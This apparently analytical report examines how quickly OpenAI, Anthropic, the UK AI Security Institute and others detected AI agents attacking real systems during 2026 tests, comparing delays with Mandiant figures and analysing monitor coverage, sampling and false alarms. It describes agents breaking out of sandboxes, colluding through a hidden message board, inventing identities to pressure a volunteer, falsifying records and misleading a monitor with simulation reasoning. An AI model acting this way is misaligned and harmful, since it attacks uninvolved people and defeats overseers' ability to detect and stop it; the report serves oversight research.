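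Outsiders can check the dates in Philadelphia because the police published their own account. They cannot check the dates of most of the other October cases because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and some details, both to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and at the organisations' request. In one case similar to the false tip, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the last step.

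Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude, unable to complete a task as given, works around a restriction instead of stopping. Such actions are harder to search for than a break-in because a test that involves browsing the live web produces many ordinary page visits and form submissions. Evidence of internet access therefore does not distinguish a harmful run from a normal one. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal tests, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

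### How the UK AI Security Institute caught Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected harmful actions by Mythos 5 in about three days through its own security monitoring. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

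In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure one of the project's volunteers to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's work within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Detection took roughly two to three and a half days, depending on when on July 25 the activity began.

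Someone outside AISI publicly challenged the malicious code, and the agent responded by editing its previous activity to make it look harmless. The agent must still have been running then, so the challenge came before AISI shut it down and probably before the alert. But the challenger had no obvious way to know that the code came from a British government test, or whom to tell.

AISI was also somewhat fortunate that the agent used a conspicuous kind of traffic, which triggered its general security monitoring. That monitoring was not designed to watch what agents did during a test. An agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI wrote that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

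Still, AISI noticed within days, while Anthropic took months to notice the cases in Irregular's tests. AISI arguably had the harder task, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access and had to distinguish suspicious traffic from legitimate downloads. Irregular's tests should have had no internet traffic, so a single outside connection would have shown that something was wrong.

Warnings can also be slow to reach other organisations that test the same model. Anthropic knew by July 24 that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a hacking test. AISI's agents began their unauthorised actions the next day. Anthropic published its findings on July 30, two days after AISI stopped its runs.

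Anthropic counts the AISI case separately from its four break-ins, so finding out how often Mythos 5 has attacked real targets in tests means combining reports from at least two organisations. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

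## How do these delays compare with other developers and ordinary security teams?

OpenAI took eight to nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in, less than the median of 14 days for intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Anthropic's longest delay, six to eight months, was well above Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage. But both companies had a large advantage over ordinary security teams because they ran the agents themselves and kept full records of what the agents did. Other AI developers would make a fairer comparison, but most publish no detection times.

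### Incidents at Google, Alibaba and Meta

In September 2026 Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three real companies during a hacking test. The model reached the companies' websites with public information and guessed credentials, according to The National's *Google says Gemini model hacked three companies during test* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributed this to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner, a cause similar to Anthropic's. A developer that relies on another company to isolate a test evidently needs its own check that the isolation works.

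Google disclosed a security lapse about eight weeks after OpenAI did. By then, it was one of the few AI labs that had not already done so, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

Alibaba described an incident of its own months before any of these disclosures. *Let It Flow* (2025), the company's paper on an agent called ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations early one morning. The traffic came from the servers training ROME. Some of it was probing Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

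The team met urgently but wrongly assumed that someone had misconfigured the network rules or that an outsider had broken in. The violations then came back at irregular intervals over several runs. Eventually the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the team's processors to mining and, in one case, had opened a remote-access link to an outside address, although its tasks included no instructions to do either.

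The paper gives no dates, so the delay could have been days or weeks. It does show that people can take time to recognize a problem even after an automatic alarm works, as happened at OpenAI after the alert of June 27. The firewall probably caught ROME because criminals often mine cryptocurrency on hijacked cloud servers, and security products are designed to detect it. The firewall would have been much less likely to flag the notes that OpenAI's agents passed through a shared package store.

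At Meta, the harm came from an agent's advice. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported the incident in March 2026 from internal messages and an incident report. A Meta engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer followed the advice, which was wrong, and employees without authorisation could then see sensitive company and user data. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information but said that "no user data was mishandled".

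The exposure lasted nearly two hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, but that isn't the detection delay. If staff closed the access deliberately, someone must have noticed the exposure within two hours, which is fast. But the agent's first forbidden action was the forum post, which may have been up for some time before anyone acted on its advice. The post would also have been hard to flag, because a post with bad advice looks much like one with good advice.

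### METR's collection of 44 incidents

The broadest collection of cases is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR describes it as the first cross-industry assessment of the risk that agents inside AI companies act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information.

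An online catalogue that goes with the report, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. They come from four places:

- 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models (13 of these cases involve Claude Mythos Preview);
- 18 from METR's own tests of what models can do;
- 3 from an OpenAI blog post;
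- 2 from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR scores each case on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Both scales have four tiers, which correspond to how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In 25 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

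The catalogue therefore estimates how hard each case was to detect, but does not report how long anyone took to detect it. It also gives little information about how the cases were discovered. METR found its own 18 by reviewing test results, picking the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. An AI agent found the public cases by searching published documents, so the companies had already detected them. The report's appendix has fuller records, including transcripts from METR's own tests.

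No agent in the 44 cases managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its transcript. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them if developers applied it. Anthropic's discovery of its break-ins in stored transcripts supports this. But an agent that did erase its transcript would probably not be in the catalogue, so we can't tell from the 44 cases how often that happens. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

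The catalogue also doesn't show which company's agents behave worst. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 cases from public documents, most likely because it publishes more cases.

### How long ordinary intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's figures are the usual benchmark for break-ins by people. In 52% of its 2025 investigations, the victim organisation found the first evidence itself, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders such as the police or a security company gave the first notice in 34%, and the attackers in the remaining 14%. In ransomware cases, where attackers have to announce themselves to demand a ransom, they were the first to tell the victim 44% of the time.

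Intruders went undetected for a median of nine days in organisations that found the intrusion themselves, compared with 25 days in those that heard about it from someone else. A third of the organisations first learned of the intrusion from an outside source.

AI developers can't yet count on outsiders to alert them to harmful actions by their agents. Outsiders who notice an agent generally can't tell who is running it, as the Hugging Face case showed, so the developer may be the only organisation that can recognise that its agent was responsible.

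Two groups of intruders went undetected much longer than the rest. Spies had a median dwell time of 122 days, and so did North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. The IT workers are probably the closest human equivalent to a misbehaving agent, because the company has given them accounts and tasks, and much of what they do is ordinary work.

Mandiant's sample consists of targeted attacks that the firm's consultants investigated, so it probably leaves out many small intrusions that an organisation's own staff caught within minutes. The median for all detected intrusions may well be lower than 14 days.

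### How well monitoring works in AI cloud services

Two Microsoft studies measure how quickly staff deal with failures in the cloud services that run AI models. The failures are mostly slowdowns, crashes and failed deployments, with no intruder involved, but the studies show how well monitoring works on a new kind of system.

Automatic monitoring works less well on generative-AI services than on older systems. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services with those in its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents but only 13.7% of the others. The monitors on the AI services also had a higher false-alarm rate, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Staff took 72% longer on average to mitigate the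 AI incidents, though the study gives the times only in arbitrary units (1.12 for AI incidents and 0.65 for the others) because the actual figures are confidential.

Chen and colleagues partly blame the newness of the services, nearly half of which were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. They were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 for other services. Users rather than monitors often reported a model's bad answers, because a service can appear to be working normally when it returns one. Harmful agent runs pose a similar problem, since the software around the agent keeps working as designed.

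*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft system that runs language models for customers. Automatic alerts came before any customer's report in 115 of them, or 74%. Staff mitigated three quarters of April's incidents within about 32 hours of onset, and three quarters of May's within about 49 hours. The study doesn't report detection times separately, but staff normally have to detect a failure before they can mitigate it, so detection probably took less than two days in at least three quarters of the cases.

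Monitors missed a smaller share of incidents in this study (26%) than in the earlier one (38.3%). That may not be an improvement, because Ranganathan and colleagues counted only serious incidents and looked at one system.

### The figures side by side

The intervals below have different start and end points, so only some of them are directly comparable.

| Case or group | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
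| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | Agents' first command on Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI links the attack to its agents | 8.3 to 9.3 days |
| Hugging Face, same break-in | Agents' first command on its servers | Hugging Face recognises the attack | Under 46 hours |
| Anthropic, earliest known break-in | Break-in | Anthropic finds it in stored transcripts | About 6 to 8 months |
| Anthropic, three later break-ins | Break-in | Anthropic finds them in stored transcripts | At most 114 days |
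| Anthropic, false police tip | Agent submits the tip | Anthropic discovers it | 72 days |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking exercise | Agents' first unauthorised action | Monitoring alert that led to shutdown | About 2 to 3.5 days |
| Meta, data exposure (AI Incident Database) | Data becomes accessible | Access ends | Nearly 2 hours |
| All intrusions in 2025 (Mandiant) | Intruder gets in | First detection | Median 14 days |
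| Espionage and North Korean IT workers (Mandiant) | Intruder gets in | First detection | Median 122 days for each |
| Serious failures in a Microsoft AI service (Ranganathan and colleagues) | Failure begins | Staff mitigate it | Three quarters within about 32 hours (April 2025) or 49 hours (May 2025) |

Hugging Face's figure is the most comparable to Mandiant's, because both measure how long a victim took to notice an intruder. Hugging Face noticed much faster than Mandiant's median. Two of the companies in Anthropic's cases apparently did much worse, since neither had noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them.

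The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic measure how long each company took to discover that its own agent had carried out an intrusion. Ordinary security statistics have no equivalent, because a criminal group already knows that it is attacking someone.

OpenAI's position in the table also depends on when the count starts. Its agents first reached the internet through the package store 54 days before the decisive alert, which is nearly four times Mandiant's median. But agents misusing a package store from within are arguably more like the fraudulent IT worker, and 54 days is fairly quick by that standard.

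### Why the comparison is rough

Detection should be easier for AI developers than for other organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had their agents' transcripts, while a security team looking for a human intruder has to work from traces on its machines. Mandiant describes skilled intruders who clear logs and disguise the files they change. A developer that takes 14 days to notice its own agent's harmful actions is therefore doing considerably worse than a hospital or bank that takes 14 days to notice an intruder.

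Finding a human intruder earlier usually cuts the intrusion short. Anthropic's attacking runs, however, ended within a day or two of active work, so nearly all of the delay came after the agents had stopped. The remaining danger was that stolen credentials still worked and the victims did not know they had been attacked. A developer has to detect such an agent within hours to limit what it does.

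Agents can do a lot in those hours. Hugging Face recovered about 7,700 actions from July 11 alone, an average of more than five a minute over the full day. Hundreds of agents shared that work, so the rate mostly reflects how many there were rather than how fast each one worked. But developers do run agents in such numbers, so a day's delay can allow far more damage than it would with a small team of human intruders.

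Human criminals have become faster too. One group often breaks in and then passes the access to another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time for this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The hand-off is only one step of an intrusion, though, and spies still prefer to work slowly to avoid attention.

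Harmful actions by the developers' agents can be hard to spot because they can look very much like the work the agents were told to do. Scanning a network is suspicious in most companies, but in a hacking test it may be the assignment. OpenAI had given its agents a login for the package store, so many of their visits to it were legitimate, which helps to explain why the early activity there alarmed nobody. This resemblance is a much weaker excuse for Anthropic's four break-ins, which happened in tests that should have had no internet connection. The developers' advantages probably outweigh this difficulty, at least for break-ins into outside systems.

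### What the published record leaves out

Even the cases that have become public are hard to compare. Alibaba's case is undated. Meta's became public because The Information obtained internal documents, and the two-hour figure leaves out the time before the exposure began. METR's catalogue doesn't name the companies behind the two cases it received anonymously. With so few dated cases, nobody can calculate a meaningful average for AI developers or say whether OpenAI and Anthropic are slower than their competitors.

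Developers also usually leave out the number of runs, though Anthropic gave it for its July review. Without that number, a low incident count could mean that a company's agents behave well, that it runs few tests, or that it has not looked very hard. A developer that never searches its transcripts has no delays to report. OpenAI and Anthropic have the most visible failures because they have published the most detail.

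METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, according to The Decoder. To show detection delays, each entry would need only the times of onset, first signal, recognition and containment, and who or what raised the alarm. Companies often have this information already. Alibaba's team identified its agent by matching the firewall's timestamps to the training records, so it could probably have published its detection delay in one sentence.

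## Why did monitoring miss the actions?

Monitoring missed most of the harmful actions because it did not cover the runs in which they happened. OpenAI's monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic reviewed only a sample of most test transcripts, and only after the tests had ended. When both companies later ran their monitors on the old transcripts, most of the monitors flagged the break-ins, but one of Anthropic's would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the events as not real.

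### Runs that no monitor covered

Before July, OpenAI used AI models to read its agents' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that this monitoring had focused on internal coding and not on research workloads. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's shorter public account, adds that the monitors also covered many training runs of its most advanced models. The monitors did not cover the hacking tests in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

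It is less clear what happened in training, where the first message board and the first unauthorised internet access arose, because OpenAI doesn't say whether its monitors covered those runs. The agents' chains of thought did contain evidence. A later review of them found that the more serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the training runs behind the research model.

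Both companies' hacking tests also lacked the safeguards in their public products, but Anthropic's classifiers for hacking requests would have been little use there. When Anthropic ran three versions of them on transcripts of its first three break-ins, every version flagged the instructions, probably because these described a hacking exercise. When judging only the agents' actions, each version still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the agent reached the internet. A single flag ends the session, so the classifiers would have prevented the break-ins, but Anthropic could not have run the tests either.

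A hacking test needs a monitor that can use the limits of the exercise to distinguish an attack on the practice machine from an attack on anything else. Neither company had such a monitor running on the tests that went wrong.

Monitoring also had gaps outside tests. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own risk assessment, describes an agent that an Anthropic employee ran on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log or monitor this employee's AI use. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check. If the agent had copied data instead, perhaps nobody would have noticed,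 because nothing would have been missing.

Anthropic also ran a platform for outside contractors for eleven months without the filters that block requests about biological weapons. The setting that turned the filters off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so the logs looked as if nobody had asked anything dangerous. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. This case involved contractors, not agents, but a missing monitor on agents would be just as easy to overlook.

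OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face attack. But a rule based on capability leaves out weaker models, and the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

### A sandbox that both companies thought was sealed

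Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of Irregular's environment. Neither company knew that the environment was connected to the internet. Their mistake led monitoring to fail along with containment, because monitoring seems less necessary when an agent is attacking fictional companies in a sealed sandbox and is unlikely to hurt anyone.

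Either company could have discovered the connection. Anthropic lists several measures that would have helped, including checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs in real time and reading transcripts or network records more thoroughly. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox would probably have revealed the connection.

The transcripts also contained warning signs that would have been easy to detect automatically. In the January case, the agent accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its testing software, and the agent tried to give up seven more times. An alert for failed abort commands could have drawn attention to the run before the agent left the exercise.

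In the Mythos 5 case, there was plenty of time to intervene. The agent decided to publish a malicious package within its first 70 actions but didn't succeed until about action 1,400. In between, it tried to register email accounts, looked for a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Few of these steps are normal in a hacking exercise, so even a fairly crude live monitor might have stopped the run before it harmed anyone.

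### How much a sample catches

Suppose a company reviews a random fraction *s* of its runs, and an incident spans *k* runs. Each run escapes review with probability 1 − *s*, so all of them escape with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*. The chance of reviewing at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

If a developer reviews 5% of its runs, it has a 5% chance of seeing an incident that spans one run. With seven runs, the chance of reviewing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Anthropic's four break-ins took seven runs, four of which were against the same company. Reviewing one of the seven would have revealed only one incident, but might have prompted a search that found the others.

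The formula assumes that the company picks each run independently, that any one of the *k* runs would reveal the incident, and that the reviewer recognises it. If the company instead picks whole batches, and all seven runs are in the same batch, the chance drops from 30% back to 5%.

Reviewers also miss some of the harmful runs they read. If a reviewer recognises a harmful run with probability *r*, the chance of detection becomes 1 − (1 − *sr*)^*k*. If the reviewer misses half of them, the 30% chance falls to about 16%. Even if the same reviewer read every run, they would have only a 50% chance of catching an incident that spans one run.

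| Share of runs reviewed | Harmful runs the reviewer recognises | 1-run incident | 7-run incident | 700-run incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | All | 0.2% | 1.4% | 75% |
| 0.2% | Half | 0.1% | 0.7% | 50% |
| 5% | All | 5% | 30% | Over 99% |
| 5% | Half | 2.5% | 16% | Over 99% |
| 25% | All | 25% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 25% | Half | 12.5% | 61% | Over 99% |

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a random 1% of OpenAI's runs would almost certainly have included at least one attacker. Someone would have had to read that run within a day or two to limit the damage. Sampling works much less well for cases like Anthropic's, where a single agent acts alone.

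The formula probably overestimates AI reviewers, because it treats their mistakes as independent. If a reviewer misses one run because it accepts a certain excuse, it will probably miss other runs with the same excuse. Greenblatt and the other outside investigators, for example, used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for agents that had falsified the record of their own actions. It found clear evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, but the investigators came across several more that it had missed.

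Falsified records can mislead any monitor that relies on them. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Greenblatt and the other investigators found false results in the transcripts they received from OpenAI, though only in small tests. Both accounts can be true if the monitors use a record separate from those transcripts. The agents apparently did not alter their chains of thought, which made the tampering easier to find.

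According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's sampling rates varied widely with the kind of traffic:

- Some outputs from common coding agents: all of them
- Consequential actions by coding agents: 25%
- Other internal traffic in which a model used tools: 0.2%
- Everything else: 0.02%, applied inconsistently

The seven hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all fell in the 0.2% category. If Anthropic sampled whole runs at that rate, it had a 1.4% chance of picking at least one of them.

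ai.rud.is does not say whether the system samples single actions. If it does, the chance of sampling some part of the run is much higher. The Mythos 5 run contained about 1,880 actions, so a 0.2% sample would include about four of them on average and would have a 98% chance of including at least one. Detection would then depend mostly on whether the monitor recognised the sampled actions as harmful.

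### The cost of false alarms

Companies sample partly because someone has to deal with whatever a monitor flags. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts sent 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to a second stage. Only seven of those, about one in 1.3 million, came from the four known break-ins. The first stage did not look for harm, so the others were not strictly false alarms, but they still needed reading. A person spending five minutes on each would need about 380 working years.

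Anthropic gave that job to Claude, but even a very accurate AI reviewer can flag more transcripts than people can check. If Claude had wrongly flagged one transcript in a thousand, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to read. Anthropic's researchers receive about 50 cases a week from its regular monitoring, according to ai.rud.is. At that rate, the false alarms would have taken them three and a half years.

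Checking alarms is a burden mostly because harmful runs are so rare. Suppose a monitor catches every harmful run and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones. On the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review, it would raise about 141 false alarms and also flag the six runs that Anthropic found. A small team could check those in a few days. On the 481 million transcripts, the same monitor would raise about 481,000 false alarms and seven real ones. Extending a monitor to more kinds of work closes gaps in coverage, but usually makes each alarm less likely to be real.

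A live monitor's false alarms also interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's new live monitor blocks the flagged action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules are sensible if alerts are rare. If false alarms halted ordinary research several times a day, staff would be under pressure to make the monitor less sensitive or to dismiss its alerts quickly.

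Anthropic says its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false positives, though these alerts were about training environments rather than individual runs. By spring 2026, the company was building environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated monitors flagged. According to Anthropic, the mistaken dismissals left flawed environments in training for longer.

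### Would today's monitors have caught the break-ins?

OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the agents' early activity and paged its security team more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. The agents first obtained confidential settings from Hugging Face early on July 11, so the page would have come by early on July 10. That might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the earlier takeover of a Modal customer's rented machine on July 9. OpenAI doesn't say which action would have triggered the page or exactly when.

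Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this claim. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Paging the responders would have helped only if they had then stopped the runs, and they did not stop them after the June 27 alert.

Anthropic found that the live blocking monitors it built after the incidents reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but it gave no figures. It also tested auto mode, a feature of its coding product Claude Code in which a classifier checks actions before they run, and an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards. The results below cover the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July.

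| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for hacking requests | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Auto mode | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, full transcript | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the case |
| Offline monitor, chain of thought removed | Flagged about 50% of actions | No result given | Did not flag the case |

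Auto mode's figure was probably only 7% because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions allowed. A high figure doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent can carry on after a block. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again and was usually blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company.

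### How Mythos 5's reasoning misled the offline monitor

Reading an agent's reasoning usually helps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about breaking in and deceiving the grader.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the offline monitor to classify the model's actions as permitted. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

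Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests why. The researchers showed the result of each action in the run, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. These copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the agent had clearly recognised such evidence in the results of only about 1% of its actions. So the model could tell that the systems were real when it had not first read a long argument that they were simulated. A monitor that reads the argument along with the evidence may make the same mistake as the agent.

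Removing the reasoning does not work in every case, however. In the internal research model's case, the monitor raised a flag only because the agent had noticed the harm and written about it. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the actions alone did not show that anyone had been harmed. A monitor that read every transcript both with and without the reasoning would probably have caught all three cases, but it would cost more to run and raise more false alarms.

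A 1% flag rate on a run of 1,880 actions would still produce about 19 flags, but Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the case. Sampling may be part of the reason. If the system had sampled single actions at 0.2%, and the flags had been spread randomly through the run, the chance of sampling at least one flagged action would have been about 4%. With the reasoning removed, the chance would have been about 85%. In this case, judging the same small sample more accurately could have helped more than taking a much larger sample.

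Anthropic says it is making the offline monitor harder to mislead. In the meantime, it runs an extra classifier on internal use, with instructions aimed at incidents like these.

### Why tests on past incidents look too good

A monitor's designers can adjust it until it catches the incidents they already know about. OpenAI acknowledges that it used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitoring better at detecting the behaviour in this incident. That is a sensible way to improve a monitor. But if the monitor behind the "more than a day" claim included those improvements, the claim is weak evidence of how quickly it would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

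Even choosing between versions of a monitor can make the results misleading. Suppose a team writes 20 versions and picks the one that catches the most past incidents. Each version has a 50% chance of catching any given incident, independently of the others. The chance that a particular version catches all three past incidents is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 93%. The team would very likely end up with a monitor that had caught every past incident but would miss about half of the new ones. Real versions resemble each other, so the effect would be smaller, but the chosen monitor's record would still tend to overstate how well it would catch new incidents.

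The known incidents are also probably easier to detect than the unknown ones. Neither Anthropic's larger search nor a test on break-ins that reached the internet provides much evidence about agents that stay inside the company's own network. Future agents may also behave differently, for example by writing less about their plans.

Neither company has published how often its new monitors flag harmless runs, so even a perfect record on past incidents is hard to interpret. For example, the classifiers for hacking requests caught all three of Anthropic's cases, but they would also have stopped any other hacking test.

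Anthropic's older tools are probably a better guide to how a monitor would perform on a new kind of incident. The company designed auto mode to catch unintended dangerous actions in general, and the offline monitor mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage. Each did badly on one of the three cases, though three cases are too few to estimate a rate.

In a fairer test, designers would finalize the monitor before trying it on incidents they had not studied. Anthropic had a chance to do this with the UK AI Security Institute's runs of Mythos 5, whose transcripts it had not yet reviewed when it published its August risk report. The Institute had already described the attacks publicly, so even that test would not have been completely blind.

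Companies can also ask outsiders to try to evade their monitors. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March testing Anthropic's internal monitoring this way and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

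## Why did people who saw warnings let the agents keep running?

Better monitors would not have solved the whole problem, because people at OpenAI did see signs of what the agents were doing. They saw them around May 26, on June 27 and on July 5, and each time the agents kept running or soon started again. OpenAI has not published anyone's reasons. The evidence suggests that the causes were mainly organisational, in that what some staff had seen did not reach the people in charge of the response, and it was unclear who should decide to stop a run. Pressure to keep research moving may also have contributed.

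### Late May: forbidden internet access in training

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some instances of forbidden internet access. Agents misused the store that month while being trained on ordinary tasks. OpenAI described two of these tasks, neither related to hacking. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet whose source files were online, and another needed a file from a protein database.

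The Next Web wrote in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to get online. OpenAI's account is narrower. The team may not have known how the agent had reached the internet or how many others were using the board.

OpenAI does not say which team this was, whether it reported what it saw, or whether it stopped the run. The researchers in charge of a training run can presumably end it, so someone on or near that team probably could have done so. But ending one run would have left the messages in the package store for other agents to find. Someone also had to clear the board and close the route to the internet.

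Staff probably had their best chance to prevent the attack in May, because the model behind most of it did not begin training until 16 days after the sighting. But May was also when they had the least reason to expect an attack.

### June 27: advice not to stop a hacking test

By June 27, responders knew about the scanning and the message board, and had also found that agents were going through the store to reach other machines. On-call staff still advised that the ExploitGym run did not have to stop.

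The people who saw the warnings may not have known that agents had taken administrator control of the store the previous evening. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone checked. Looking at the store's list of administrators would probably have revealed it, since the agents had added two accounts of their own.

It is also unclear who decided to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff "determined" that it could, but OpenAI wrote that they "advised" this. "Advised" implies that someone else made the final decision, and OpenAI does not say who. On July 19, responders stopped the ExploitGym runs themselves, so their colleagues in June probably had the technical means to do the same.

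OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons either, or say whether anyone looked at the run again over the following week. June 27 was a Saturday, so fewer people may have been available to ask.

### July 5 and 6: a break-in treated as a server problem

By the evening of July 5, responders had clear evidence of a break-in at the store. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered.

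These leaders probably saw the incident as a compromised server, and they responded by repairing it. If they had known about the board, they would have had reason to ask why agents meant to work alone were helping one another attack the company's own systems, which they could not learn from the repair.

Hacking tests resumed on July 7, so someone must have approved the restart or at least allowed it. OpenAI doesn't say who, or what the company required before the restart. It also doesn't explain why responders didn't open an incident until 19:50 on July 5, although the store had crashed late on July 4.

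Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), called the failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". He argued that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the store and should have prepared for them to try again. This criticism is hard to answer for July, because agents had just taken over the store. That was reason enough to watch it closely once the tests restarted, even if nobody had understood the message board. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face announced the attack.

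OpenAI's two accounts, published on August 26, differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the shorter account, it wrote that they "should have" and acknowledged weaknesses in how it escalated warnings. Neither account identifies which signal should have led to which action. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contains no reasoning from OpenAI's employees. Any explanation of the three decisions is therefore partly guesswork.

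### Four possible explanations

**Odd behaviour is normal in a hacking test.** This explanation fits June 27 well, because scanning a network can be part of the assignment, although the agents were scanning OpenAI's research network, not their assigned target. It doesn't fit May, when the tasks were ordinary, and it hardly fits July, since no test called for administrator accounts on the company's package store.

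**Security and alignment teams classify such events differently.** An agent that goes online to find a missing file has broken a network rule, which is a security matter. It has also cheated on its task, which alignment researchers see often. Each team could reasonably consider its half of the problem minor. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. It is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing, which suggests that staff may have handled the May sighting as an alignment incident. This is probably the best explanation for why, in July, the leaders of a security response had not heard about a message board that other staff had already seen twice.

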